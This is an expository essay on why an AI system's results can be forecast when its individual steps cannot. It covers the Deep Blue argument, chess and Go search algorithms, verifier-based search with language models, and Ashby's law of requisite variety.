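# Predicting an AI system's results without predicting its steps

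## The Deep Blue argument

Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in a six-game match in 1997. If it had played an ordinary club player instead, its programmers would have had no doubt that it would win, even though they could not have predicted how it would respond to a particular attack on its king.

Confidence about a result usually comes from confidence about the steps. A passenger expects the train to reach the terminus at noon because the timetable lists when it will reach each earlier station. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves in this way, so their confidence in the result had to rest on something else. The basis for that confidence matters beyond chess, because people now give AI systems whole tasks, such as repairing a program, and leave the systems to work out the steps. Anyone who does this relies on a forecast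 of the result without a forecast of the steps, and has reason to ask when such a forecast deserves belief.

*Local behaviour* is what a system does at one step in one specific situation, such as the move Deep Blue plays in a single position. The *outcome* is the later state of the world that a sequence of steps produces, such as a won game. Anyone can check a rule like "castle before the tenth move" by looking at the board, because it concerns only the form of the move. Whether a move satisfies "play a move that leads to a win" depends on what happens later, perhaps forty moves later, so nobody can check it from the move alone. A standard based on the distant consequences of actions is called a *non-local criterion*.

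A system's *goal* is the outcome it actually steers towards, whether or not its designers intended it. The *objective* is the function that designers write down for the system to maximise. In a chess program, this is typically a formula that scores a position by such things as the pieces each side has left and how freely they can move. Designers want the program to win, so they choose a score that they expect to go with winning. In a good chess program, what the designers want, the objective and the goal agree closely enough that hardly anyone distinguishes them, but in other systems they can differ. A *policy* is the rule that maps situations to actions. It can be a written list with an entry for each situation, or a computation that produces an action when it runs. Deep Blue's policy was a computation, and the argument starts from the reasons it could not have been a list.

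### Why nobody could write the moves down

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky build an argument about AI safety around Deep Blue. They begin with the popular idea that a machine can only do exactly what its makers tell it to do. If that were true, they point out, Deep Blue's programmers would have had to enter by hand a move for every chess position the machine might face.

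Deep Blue's programmers could not have built a table listing a move for every chess position, because there are far too many positions. Even with endless time and storage, the table would probably have played no better than the people who filled it in, who were not world champions, so the machine would have lost to Kasparov. A panel of grandmasters with a week for each position would surely enter better moves than any of them finds in a timed game. But the panel could not enter a move whose merit none of its members could see, and a machine that beats the best human player has to find some moves of that kind.

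So the programmers gave up prediction, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that they gave it up *necessarily*. The word is justified. Had the programmers been able to work out in advance every move that Deep Blue would play, they could have sat down opposite Kasparov and played those moves themselves. The loss was not total, of course: a player in check with one legal reply will make that reply, and anyone can foresee it. What they could not have was a general ability to predict the moves of a player much stronger than themselves. (Being less sure of a capable agent's next action than of the outcome its actions will bring about has a name, Vingean uncertainty.)

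The programmers instead had confidence in a non-local criterion. They expected the machine's moves, whatever these turned out to be, to steer the game towards positions that are won under the rules of chess. Deep Blue picked its moves by search, generating possible continuations and scoring where they led, and it traced the link between a move and its possible consequences more accurately than its programmers could. Because of this, they could not tell which move it would pick, but they could expect the move to be a good one.

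Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this confidence justifiable but say little about why. There are three reasons for it, none of which depends on knowing Deep Blue's moves in advance. The programmers had written the computation, so they knew what it was looking for. The rules of chess define a win unambiguously. And anyone could play the machine against strong opponents and count the results.

The programmers could also guarantee some things about Deep Blue's individual moves. They knew, for example, that each move would be legal, because the program considered only legal moves. Programmers can therefore be sure that a system's action will have a certain form without knowing which action it will choose. Knowing that the moves would be legal, however, was little help in predicting who would win.

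### The toaster and the aeroplane

People trust most machines because the designers worked out in advance what the machines would do in specific situations. The engineers of a nuclear reactor think through specific things that could happen inside it, such as a valve failing or the core heating up, and design the reactor so that none of these becomes a catastrophe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the simpler example of a toaster. Its designer imagines bread and what the heating element will do to it, and builds the toaster accordingly. The designer has the purpose of making toast in mind, but nothing in the toaster's workings represents that purpose. If someone puts a piece of cloth in the slot, the toaster heats it just as it would heat bread, and the cloth may catch fire.

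Deep Blue had already broken this pattern, but only within chess. It could not play checkers, let alone drive a car. Bostrom and Yudkowsky worry about systems that would act across thousands of contexts, including some that neither designers nor users had imagined. They compare such a system with humans, who do millions of different things to feed themselves. No short description of the behaviour covers farming, fishing and working in an office to pay for groceries, but all three get somebody fed. Humans even walked on the Moon, although none of their ancestors had faced a problem resembling a vacuum.

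If good behaviour across many domains is similarly varied, no list of permitted actions will capture it. The designers would have to specify it by its results, roughly as any action whose consequence is not harmful to humans. This kind of specification requires the system itself to work out the consequences of its actions, which a toaster cannot do.

The criterion used for Deep Blue, judging an action by where it leads, can also be applied to a general system, but it loses the precision that made it easy to use in chess. Under the rules of chess, every finished game is won, lost or drawn. There are no such rules for deciding which states of the world are harmful, and people disagree about many of them.

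Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that their proposal sounds unconvincing. They compare it to an engineer saying that he has no idea whether his new aeroplane will fly by flapping its wings, filling itself with helium or doing something he has never thought of, but that the design is very, very safe. No one would board the plane on that assurance, yet they find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general intelligence working on unforeseen problems. Inspecting its design might show that it was searching for solutions that people would classify as ethical, but not which solution it would find.

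The speech is absurd for an ordinary aeroplane because nothing in the aeroplane works out how to stay in the air, so the engineer has to do it beforehand. A chess programmer can reasonably say something similar about a chess machine because the machine works out its own moves. Not knowing the steps is excusable only to the extent that something else chooses them well, and the engineer must provide evidence that it does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept this requirement. They want a procedure that certifies an AI as safe only if it is safe, and they contrast it with the alchemist who cannot say how the Philosopher's Stone will turn lead into gold but assures his patron that it will.

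The proposal also has a drawback, because for some purposes people need to know a system's local behaviour, and a well-founded forecast of the outcome does not replace that knowledge. Early in the same chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask that algorithms which take over social functions be predictable to the people they govern. They compare this to judges following precedent, which lets people sign contracts knowing how a court will enforce them. Similarly, a borrower who applies for a mortgage wants to know how the bank's system will treat the application, and an assurance that the system steers towards good results overall is not much use to that borrower.

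### Three conclusions

Bostrom and Yudkowsky end with three claims about how the ethics of AI will differ from the ethics of ordinary technology. One is that an AI's specific behaviour, apart from its safety, may not be predictable even if the programmers do everything right. On this view, a system that is better at a task than the people watching it will take steps they can't predict, so unpredictable steps are not a sign of sloppy engineering.

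The argument has its largest practical consequences for verification. Engineers cannot check that a general system behaves safely in every context, because they cannot list the contexts, so they must verify what the system is trying to do. "Trying" here refers to the system's goal and need not imply an inner life. A manufacturer can test a toaster with bread a thousand times and learn nearly everything a buyer cares about. After a thousand trials of a general system, the next situation may resemble none of those tested. The trials help to the extent that they reveal something that will also hold in the new situation, and the system's goal is the obvious candidate.

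The remaining claim is that ethical cognition must itself become a subject of engineering. If the criterion is harm to people, and the system has to apply it to situations its designers never saw, then the designers have to build in the ability to judge whether consequences are harmful. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for an AI that thinks like an engineer concerned about ethics, and they do not regard careful work by ethical engineers as a substitute. This is their most ambitious conclusion and their least secure, since it depends on how much the system is able to do. Deep Blue needed no ethics because its actions affected only the chess game, and a designer who can limit a system's effects that tightly may never need to build in ethical judgment.

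### Fixed ends before Deep Blue

The idea of recognising an agent by its results rather than its movements is older than chess computers. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. Both move in a straight line if nothing is in the way. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card for ever, whereas Romeo climbs over a wall or goes round it. The lover's end is fixed and his path can change indefinitely, while the filings follow a fixed path and reach the end only if nothing happens to block it. James took the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, to be the mark of mind. The Deep Blue argument does not need this claim about mind, because predicting the result requires only the pattern James described. His examples also suggest a test, which is to put an obstacle in a system's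 way and see whether it reaches the same result by another route.

Seventy years later the dispute was about machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who had named the field of cybernetics, argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His best evidence was a checkers program that learned. It scored possible plays by weighting factors such as pieces won and mobility, and periodically recalculated which weighting best distinguished the games it had won from those it had lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that designers stop understanding many of the stages by which the machine reaches its conclusions, and may understand them again only after it has finished. He therefore warned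 that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. For example, an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt before learning that the bottles don't sell.

Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. In later comments on Wiener's work, which he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation as almost paranoid and his fears as largely unjustified.

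On the narrow question, Samuel and Wiener disagree less than they seem to. Samuel was talking about where a machine's goals come from, and Wiener about whether anyone can foresee how it will pursue them. Deep Blue supports both of them, since its programmers chose its goal but could not foresee its moves. In his phrase about subsidiary intentions, Samuel in effect grants that a machine can arrive at steps nobody entered. But his reply does little to answer Wiener's warning. If a machine has exactly the goals its programmer specified, then a programmer who specifies the wrong goals will get a machine that pursues them skillfully, in ways the programmer may not be able to follow. Samuel also assumes that somebody specified the goals, which was true of the chess and checkers programs of the time but is much less clearly true of a system that acquires its goal in training.

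### What the forecast depends on

The programmers were confident in Deep Blue because they knew its goal and had good reason to think it was competent at reaching that goal. Neither reason is enough on its own. If Deep Blue had played to lose, as a program designed for the chess variant in which players compete to give away their pieces would, its skill would have made defeat more certain. And we know that a beginner's goal is to win, but we wouldn't expect a beginner to beat Kasparov.

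The system also has to be competent in the situations it actually faces. The checkers programs that Wiener described could beat their programmers but were clumsy in the endgame, because they mostly used the same strategy at every stage, and it suited a crowded board better than a nearly empty one. Someone who had tested them only on crowded boards would have overestimated them.

A long record of wins is evidence for both conditions, that the machine is steering towards a win and that it does so skilfully, which is partly why chess is such an easy example. A defeat is harder to interpret because the result alone does not show whether the machine was steering towards a win and played badly or was steering skilfully towards something else.

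## How search produces moves that nobody specified

Deep Blue had to compute most of its moves during the game. In *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game programs, the computer scientist Aske Plaat explains that such programs consist of two functions. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores how good a position is. As a student, Plaat had learned that computers could never do anything new because they were deterministic. He then wrote his thesis on programs in which these two functions found good moves by themselves, and some of the moves looked creative. It is easiest to see how a deterministic program can find a new move in a search tree small enough to work by hand.

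### A tree with four leaves

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal in any position and what position follows each move. They therefore give a chess program its *world model*, its representation of what follows from each action. Starting from the current position, the program generates each legal move, then each legal reply, then each answer to that reply. This produces a tree with the current position as its root, the moves as its branches, and the positions where the program stops looking ahead as its leaves.

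A chess program can't follow every branch to the end of the game, where the rules would settle whether it was won, drawn or lost. It has to stop much earlier and use an evaluation function to estimate how good each position is. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts chess at about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, which makes roughly 35^80 possible sequences, a number with 124 digits.

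Chess programs usually estimated the value of a position with a weighted sum. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a strong open-source chess program, computed it at the time. People had chosen features of a position, such as each side's remaining pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, and the program multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. This works only in quiet positions. If White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, a count of the pieces is badly misleading, so Stockfish played out the captures in a small extra search before computing the sum.

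Now suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The scores below are from White's side, so White wants them high and Black wants them low.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Worst case for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| B, with one leaf changed | 4 | 9 | 4 |

Under the rule called *minimax*, White assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White. A is then worth 3 and B is worth 2, so White plays A. White would get the 9 under B only if Black made a mistake. After A, White is sure of at least 3, and gets 5 if Black makes a mistake.

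If the leaf worth 2 is changed to a 4, the program plays B instead, because B is then worth 4 in the worst case. In a real game, the leaf that changes the move could be a dozen moves away, in a position that never appears on the board. But White is sure of at least 3 both before and after the change.

An observer who knows the two scores under A and nothing about B can be certain that a minimax program will secure at least 3, since it will play A unless it finds a move with a better worst case. But the observer can't say which move it will play, because that depends on the scores under B. More generally, Plaat explains that one can prove a lower bound on the result by examining one good move at each of the program's turns and every reply to that move. Predicting the program's choice also requires knowing that its other moves are no better.

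The guarantee has limits. If the leaf worth 3 fell to 1, the program would switch to B and would be guaranteed only 2. The numbers are also estimates. A floor of 3 means that the position a few moves ahead will score at least 3 on the evaluation function, but White can still lose from there if the function is wrong about that kind of position.

Minimax as described scores every leaf, but much of that work is unnecessary. Suppose that in the original tree the program has finished with A and found that it is worth 3. It turns to B and finds that the first reply gives 2. Black can hold White to 2 after B, so B can't beat A whatever the other reply is worth, and the program skips the 9. This shortcut is called *alpha-beta pruning*. Alpha and beta are the two running bounds, which record the best result each side can already count on. The shortcut always gives the same value as full minimax.

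How much it saves depends on the order in which the program searches the moves. If the program had started with B, it would have had to score all four leaves. Chess programs therefore try promising moves first. One way to find these is to search one move deep, then two, then three, using the best moves from each round to order the next. Plaat points out that this procedure also ensures the program has an answer ready when its time runs out.

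### What Deep Blue's programmers wrote

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, three of Deep Blue's builders, described the machine in a 2002 paper in *Artificial Intelligence*. The version that beat Kasparov was an IBM computer with 30 processors and 480 purpose-built chess chips. Each chip could generate moves and evaluate positions on its own. One processor searched the first levels of the tree of possible moves and passed the positions it reached to the other processors. They searched a few moves further, and the chips searched the last few. In its longer searches during the match, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second.

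In three minutes, Deep Blue could look about 12 plies ahead on average (a ply is one move by one side), and much further along lines of forcing moves such as checks and captures. Without pruning, a 12-ply tree with 35 moves per position has about 3.4 billion billion leaves, and Deep Blue would have needed some 850 years to score them. If a program always tried the best move first, alpha-beta pruning would cut the number to under 4 billion, which Deep Blue could score in half a minute. No program orders its moves perfectly, but good ones come close enough to make the method practical.

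The evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features, ranging from a certain piece on a certain square to relationships among several pieces. The programmers had given each feature a value, so the function contained human judgments about positions, but the moves that came out could look quite different from those judgments. For example, a program can sacrifice its queen without anyone having written a rule about when to do so. Its evaluation function may value a queen above every other piece, but the program will still give up its queen if every reply leads to a position at the end of the search with a better score than it could get by keeping the queen.

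Grandmasters had prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand, and in those positions Deep Blue could play the move in the book. Anyone with a copy could have predicted these moves. The popular idea that a machine plays only what people have entered was correct for this part of the game.

Once the game left the opening book, Deep Blue chose its moves by search. People had programmed the rules of chess, the features to evaluate and their values, the conditions for searching a line more deeply and the way to spend the available time. Deep Blue computed which positions lay ahead, what they scored and which move led to the best of them. No line of the program was written for the position on the board at move 30 of the second game. On Samuel's view, the programmers had still specified the move played there indirectly, but they didn't know what it would be, because deriving it took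 billions of steps that no person had carried out.

### Searching by sampling

The same design failed at Go. A Go position has about 250 legal moves, and nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for the game. Progress came in 2006 with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores some lines heavily and others hardly at all. Plaat's generation of programmers had learned to make a program try every move, since one that looks harmless may lead to a deep attack. The new method missed moves by design, and it worked much better in Go.

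The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which combined this search with two neural networks. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. DeepMind trained a *policy network* on 30 million positions from human games to predict an expert's next move, and its predictions were correct 57% of the time on games not used in training. DeepMind also trained a *value network* on games the program had played against itself to predict the winner from a single position. The policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves, and the value network shortened it by evaluating positions before the game was over.

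AlphaGo's search runs many simulations, each starting from the current position and going down the tree one move at a time. At every step, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network assigned to the move and N is the number of earlier visits to it. For example, if one move has a P of 0.6 and 11 visits, and another has a P of 0.1 and none, then with a constant of proportionality of 1 their bonuses are 0.05 and 0.1. The next simulation tries the second move unless the first move's Q is higher by more than 0.05.

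When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo can add the new position and get probabilities for its moves from the policy network. It then estimates the position's value with the value network and by playing a fast, crude game to the end, and combines the two estimates. It includes the result in the average for every move along the path. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 while evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

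AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor program for chess, shogi and Go, did without human games and without the crude playouts. It has a single network that takes a position and outputs both move probabilities p and a predicted result v. The network starts with random parameters and plays against itself, using tree search to choose the moves. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce this quantity (plus a small penalty on large parameters):

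(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

In the first term, z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), so v becomes a better forecast of who will win. In the second term, π(a) is the probability the search gave to move a, based on how often it visited that move, so p moves towards the moves the search visited most. The network learns to predict immediately what the search took many simulations to find, so the next search starts from better predictions. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it searched 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

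AlphaZero's designers specified less than Deep Blue's did. They supplied the rules of the game, including how to score a finished game, and a training procedure, but no features of a good position. Anyone who wants to know why the program rates a position highly therefore can't consult a list of features like Deep Blue's, which had 8,000.

Monte Carlo tree search gives weaker guarantees than alpha-beta. Alpha-beta accounts for every reply within its search depth, so it guarantees a minimum score, at least as measured by its evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search averages over the lines it happened to visit, and these averages approach the minimax value only as the number of simulations grows without limit. Confidence in AlphaGo therefore had to depend more on its record in games.

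Training can also produce strong moves that nobody entered, even without search during play. DeepMind trained a version of the policy network by self-play and let it choose moves with no search. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. The network had evidently learned much of what search finds during training, and researchers have since looked for planning inside such networks.

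### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was so odd that a commentator checked his screens for a mistake, according to Google Arts & Culture. On the Google blog, DeepMind put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game. Lee said afterwards that none of AlphaGo's moves had seemed unreasonable to him, Motherboard reported.

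The search rule can lead AlphaGo to such a move because human habits influence where it looks first, while the simulation results determine what it plays. In the version of AlphaGo that DeepMind had published that January, P came from the network that imitated human players. Google says only that the figure is based on DeepMind's data. If the match version worked the same way and P for this move was about 0.0001, a rival move with a P of 0.3 would have kept the larger bonus until it had received about 3,000 visits. A move with such a small bonus can end up with the most visits only if the simulations through it go very well.

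Anyone who tried to predict AlphaGo's moves by asking what a great human player would do had practically no chance of naming move 37. Predicting that AlphaGo would win was much easier, since it had already won the first game. It went on to win the match 4–1.

The move's rarity doesn't show that it was good. DeepMind gave the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only defeat. A search that spends most of its visits on likely replies can miss a strong reply that it rates as unlikely. Researchers later found ways to beat superhuman Go programs.

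### Fully specified and still unpredictable

Every step a chess program takes follows from its code, so a person with the code and enough patience could work out its move with pencil and paper, but they would be running the program very slowly. For a hard position, nobody knows a general method that finds the move with much less work, and the four-leaf tree suggests why. A single distant leaf can reverse the choice, so a summary that omits that leaf gives the wrong move. The practical way to predict the program's move is to run it or another program about as strong.

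The second option is less reliable than the first. Any strong program will find the move if only one saves the game, but when four moves are about equally good, two excellent programs may well choose differently, and the same program may change its choice with another minute of search. A wrong prediction also matters least to the result in these cases.

Some moves are easy to predict. Recapturing a queen is usually obvious, and a forecaster with AlphaGo's policy network could name an expert's next move more than half the time, from about 250 legal moves. So the claim that nobody can predict a strong program means that no method is *reliable* across all positions and also takes little computation. Predictions will tend to fail where the program's search has found something the forecaster missed, and those moves often decide games.

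Randomness is a different obstacle to prediction. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, ran experiments with a version of Stockfish that deliberately adds randomness to its choice of moves. One run of an identical copy with the same limits reveals a deterministic search's next move, but with a randomized program, even many runs reveal at best how likely each move is. Randomness doesn't explain strength, since a player who picks legal moves at random is very hard to predict but plays badly.

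AlphaGo ran its simulations on many processors at once without synchronizing them, so small differences in timing could affect which lines of play it explored. Two runs from the same position might then produce different moves, even without a random choice at the end.

A chess program's moves are hard to predict because predicting them takes so much computation, and an opponent at the board must also finish the prediction before the program moves. People sometimes connect this unpredictability with undecidability, but Alan Turing's theorem is about whether programs stop. He proved that no single procedure can determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will ever do so. A chess program on a clock stops when its time is up, and whoever runs it gets the move. Even perfect play is computable in principle, because chess is a finite game and a large enough computer could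 work backwards from the final positions.

The program doesn't need to predict its opponent's moves correctly. In an informal game that DeepMind analysed, AlphaGo's search predicted one reply from Fan Hui, but he played another. He later said in his commentary that he preferred the move AlphaGo had predicted. A search that prepares for the best reply loses nothing if the opponent plays a weaker one. This is also why White got 5 in the small tree when Black chose the wrong reply after A.

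### Search with language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities it computes. Given the same problem 50 times, it may produce 50 different attempts. Many systems from 2025 and 2026 use this variation to search for solutions. The model generates candidates, a *verifier* scores them, and the system returns the one with the best score. The language model and the verifier serve the same purposes as AlphaGo's policy network and evaluation function, respectively.

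Repeated sampling can make a system much more likely to produce a correct answer. If each attempt at a bug fix independently has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 50 is right is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But the system still has to identify the right one. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct fix and also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 attempts, it will accept the 50 correct ones and about 48 of the 950 wrong ones. A system that returns the first fix to pass will then be wrong nearly half the time, however many attempts it makes. If the verifier accepts only one wrong fix in 1,000, the system will be right about 98% of the time.

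The choice of verifier depends on the task. In formal mathematics, the model writes a proof in a language that a computer can check. A proof checker comes close to the rules of chess, because it accepts a proof only if each step follows. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. For program repair, the usual verifier is a set of tests, which covers only the cases somebody thought to include. Essays and business plans have no exact check, so developers often train a second model to grade them. For questions with a short final answer, developers can avoid the expense of training a grader by taking the model's most common answer. This works if the model's wrong answers differ from one another, but not if it tends to repeat the same mistake.

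A system can also score unfinished work. In tree search over reasoning, the model proposes several next steps, a verifier scores each partial solution, and the system extends the most promising ones. This method closely resembles AlphaGo's but has been harder to get working. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its January 2025 paper on R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, that it had tried Monte Carlo tree search and run into two difficulties. A text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess game, and it was hard to train a model to judge a half-finished solution. Chess programmers also had to evaluate unfinished games, but they could use a count of the pieces as a rough guide.

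Search works better when the system can score complete attempts automatically and build on the good ones. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has language models propose changes to a program. It runs each changed program, scores it with a user-supplied function and bases further proposals on the high scorers. The user defines a good result but may have no idea what the winning program will look like, which is roughly the position Deep Blue's programmers were in.

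Models such as R1 also do something like search without a separate verifier. In the text they write before answering, they may try one approach, find a contradiction, drop it and start another. The same network proposes the steps and judges them, so there is no separate evaluation function for an engineer to inspect.

A chess program can explore a thousand losing lines without affecting the game, because it can use the rules to work out the consequences of a move without playing it. A system that repairs software can do nearly the same by running each attempt on a separate copy of the code. But a system deciding whether to email a customer can't compute the reply from rules. It has to rely on the model's prediction of it, and once it has sent the email, it can't go back and try a different one.

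## Why a steady outcome needs varied actions

A chess program's moves are hard to predict because so much computation goes into them. Steering a car along a winding lane takes far less computation, but a blindfolded passenger still couldn't say when the driver will next turn the wheel left. Yet the passenger can be fairly sure that the car will stay on the road. It stays there because the driver keeps turning the wheel, and if the driver held the wheel still, the car would leave the road at the first bend.

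The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used the winding lane as an example in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in animals and machines. He also worked out how much the actions have to vary to keep the result the same, and called this the *law of requisite variety*.

### A dial with eight positions

Ashby presented regulation as a game between two players. One is the *disturbance*, D, a change that would alter the result if nothing countered it, such as a bend in the lane. The other is the *regulator*, R, which responds to the disturbance, as a driver does. A table that neither player can change lists the outcome, E, for each combination of disturbance and response.

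Suppose a dial has eight positions around a circle, numbered clockwise from 0 to 7, with the pointer at 0. A fault pushes the pointer clockwise by 0 to 7 positions. A regulator detects the size of the push and turns the pointer back. If it can turn the pointer back by any number of positions from 0 to 7, it matches the push, and the pointer always ends at 0. If it can only turn the pointer back by 0 or 4, it leaves pushes of 0 to 3 alone and turns the pointer back by 4 after larger pushes, so the pointer can end at 0, 1, 2 or 3.

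With only two responses, no rule can limit the pointer to fewer than four final positions across the eight pushes. Under any one response, different pushes leave the pointer in different positions, so at most one push per response can lead to a given final position. With two responses, at most two pushes can lead to the same position, so eight pushes need at least four.

### The law in bits

To measure variety when some cases are more likely than others, Ashby used *entropy*, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If the possible values of a variable have probabilities p, its entropy in bits is

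H = −Σ p log₂ p

Eight equally likely pushes have an entropy of 3 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify one of them. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy. Ashby's example is a traffic light that shows four combinations of lamps for 25, 5, 25 and 5 seconds. For a motorist who arrives at a random moment, the entropy is about 1.65 bits, compared with 2 bits if the four combinations were equally likely. Ashby got 1.63 because he rounded the probabilities first.

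The law in its simplest form has two conditions. The disturbance must fix the response, so that the regulator always answers the same push in the same way. And under any one response, different disturbances must give different outcomes. Write H(D|R) for the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains, on average, for someone who knows the response. Because the disturbance fixes the response, the uncertainty about both together is just H(D), and learning the response removes H(R) of it:

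H(D|R) = H(D) − H(R)

Once the response is known, each remaining disturbance leads to a different outcome, so there is at least as much uncertainty about the outcome as about the disturbance:

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R)

Learning the response can't, on average, make anyone less certain of the outcome, so H(E) is at least as large as H(E|R). Putting these together gives the law:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

For the dial, H(D) is 3 bits. The table shows the best a regulator can do with different numbers of responses when it uses each one equally often.

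| Responses in use | Entropy of the responses | Fewest final positions | Lowest entropy of the final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 8 | 3 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 4 | 2 bits |
| 4 | 2 bits | 2 | 1 bit |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

A controller that always responds in the same way lets all the variety through, so *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) describes it as useless. Ashby summarized the law as "only variety can destroy variety" and stressed that it "owes nothing to experiment". The law concerns which arrangements of a table are possible, so no new device can break it. Experiments are needed only to find out which table applies.

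One of his exercises applies the law to a ship. From the bridge, the crew can order one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and one of fifty rudder positions every second. Together, these controls carry about 6.3 bits a second. If they are normally enough for full regulation, then countering the gusts, traffic and shoals that threaten the ship normally takes no more than about 6.3 bits a second.

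### What the observer can see

A perfect regulator holds the outcome to a single value, so H(E) is zero and its responses must have an entropy of at least 3 bits. Someone who knows that the dial's regulator always succeeds but can't see the pushes can predict the final position with certainty but will guess the response correctly only one time in eight. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, even though the regulator only does subtraction.

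Someone who sees the push and knows the rule has no uncertainty about the response. An observer who can tell only whether the push was larger than 3 still has 2 bits of uncertainty. The regulator behaves the same way in each case, so its unpredictability depends on what the observer knows.

Ashby found the same dependence in traffic lights. If a clock runs the lights, they go through a fixed cycle, so anyone who has seen the current signal can predict the next one, but a motorist who arrives at a random moment can't predict which signal will be showing. Ashby therefore refused to discuss how predictable or redundant the lights were until someone had specified the set of signals.

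Under the law's two conditions, a perfect regulator's actions also reveal the disturbance. Someone who sees the regulator turn the pointer back five places knows the push was 5. Similarly, a good heating system's logs are a rough record of the weather.

Varied actions can look constant when they are described differently. Ashby pointed out that a searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles relative to the ground, while the angle between the beam and the aircraft stays at zero. Both descriptions are correct, because they refer to different variables. But someone who predicts that the beam will point at the aircraft can't tell which part of the sky will be lit unless they know where the aircraft is.

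### Varied actions that achieve nothing

The law gives a minimum of variety, and a regulator can have that much and still fail. Suppose the dial's regulator turns the pointer back by a random number of positions, whatever the push. Its responses have an entropy of 3 bits, the same as a perfect regulator's, but the final position is random too. Ashby's more general inequality, which drops the condition that the disturbance fixes the response, covers this case:

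H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

With random responses, H(R|D) is also 3 bits, so H(E) can't fall below 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. Variation unrelated to the disturbance doesn't reduce the variety of the outcome, so an AI agent that acts differently on repeated runs of the same task isn't necessarily making its results steadier.

A regulator can also respond consistently to every disturbance and still do badly. If it turns the pointer forwards by the size of the push instead of back, the pointer ends at 0, 2, 4 or 6. This regulator uses eight responses and does no better than a regulator with only two. Varied activity alone is therefore not evidence of good regulation.

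Choosing at random between responses with the same effect doesn't change the outcome. Suppose the regulator turns the pointer back correctly but tosses a coin to decide whether to add a full turn. The pointer still always ends at 0. Someone who can't see the push now has 4 bits of uncertainty about the response, and someone who can see it has 1 bit. Similarly, a chess program can pick at random among equally good moves without playing worse, though its moves become harder to predict.

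An entropy of zero means that the outcome is constant, but doesn't show which outcome it is. A regulator that always brings the pointer to 3 satisfies the law as well as one that always brings it to 0. Ashby added a controller to his scheme, who sets the regulator's target. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome. An observer who doesn't know the target therefore can't forecast the outcome, however good the regulator is.

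A system must also use the right responses, not just have them available. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do (its intrinsic variety) from what it will do (its effective variety), and applies Ashby's law to the latter. A heater with eight settings counts as having two if its thermostat only ever uses two.

### When fewer responses are enough

In many real cases, different disturbances lead to the same outcome even if the regulator does nothing. Suppose the dial has notches at the even positions, and a pointer pushed to an odd position slips back into the notch before it. Pushes of 0 and 1 then end in the same notch, as do pushes of 2 and 3, and a regulator with four responses can always bring the pointer to 0. Ashby allowed for this by subtracting a further term, K, which is 1 bit for the notched dial:

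H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − H(R)

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, attributes K to buffering. A house with thick walls relies less on its heating system than a tent does because its walls absorb some of the changes in the weather.

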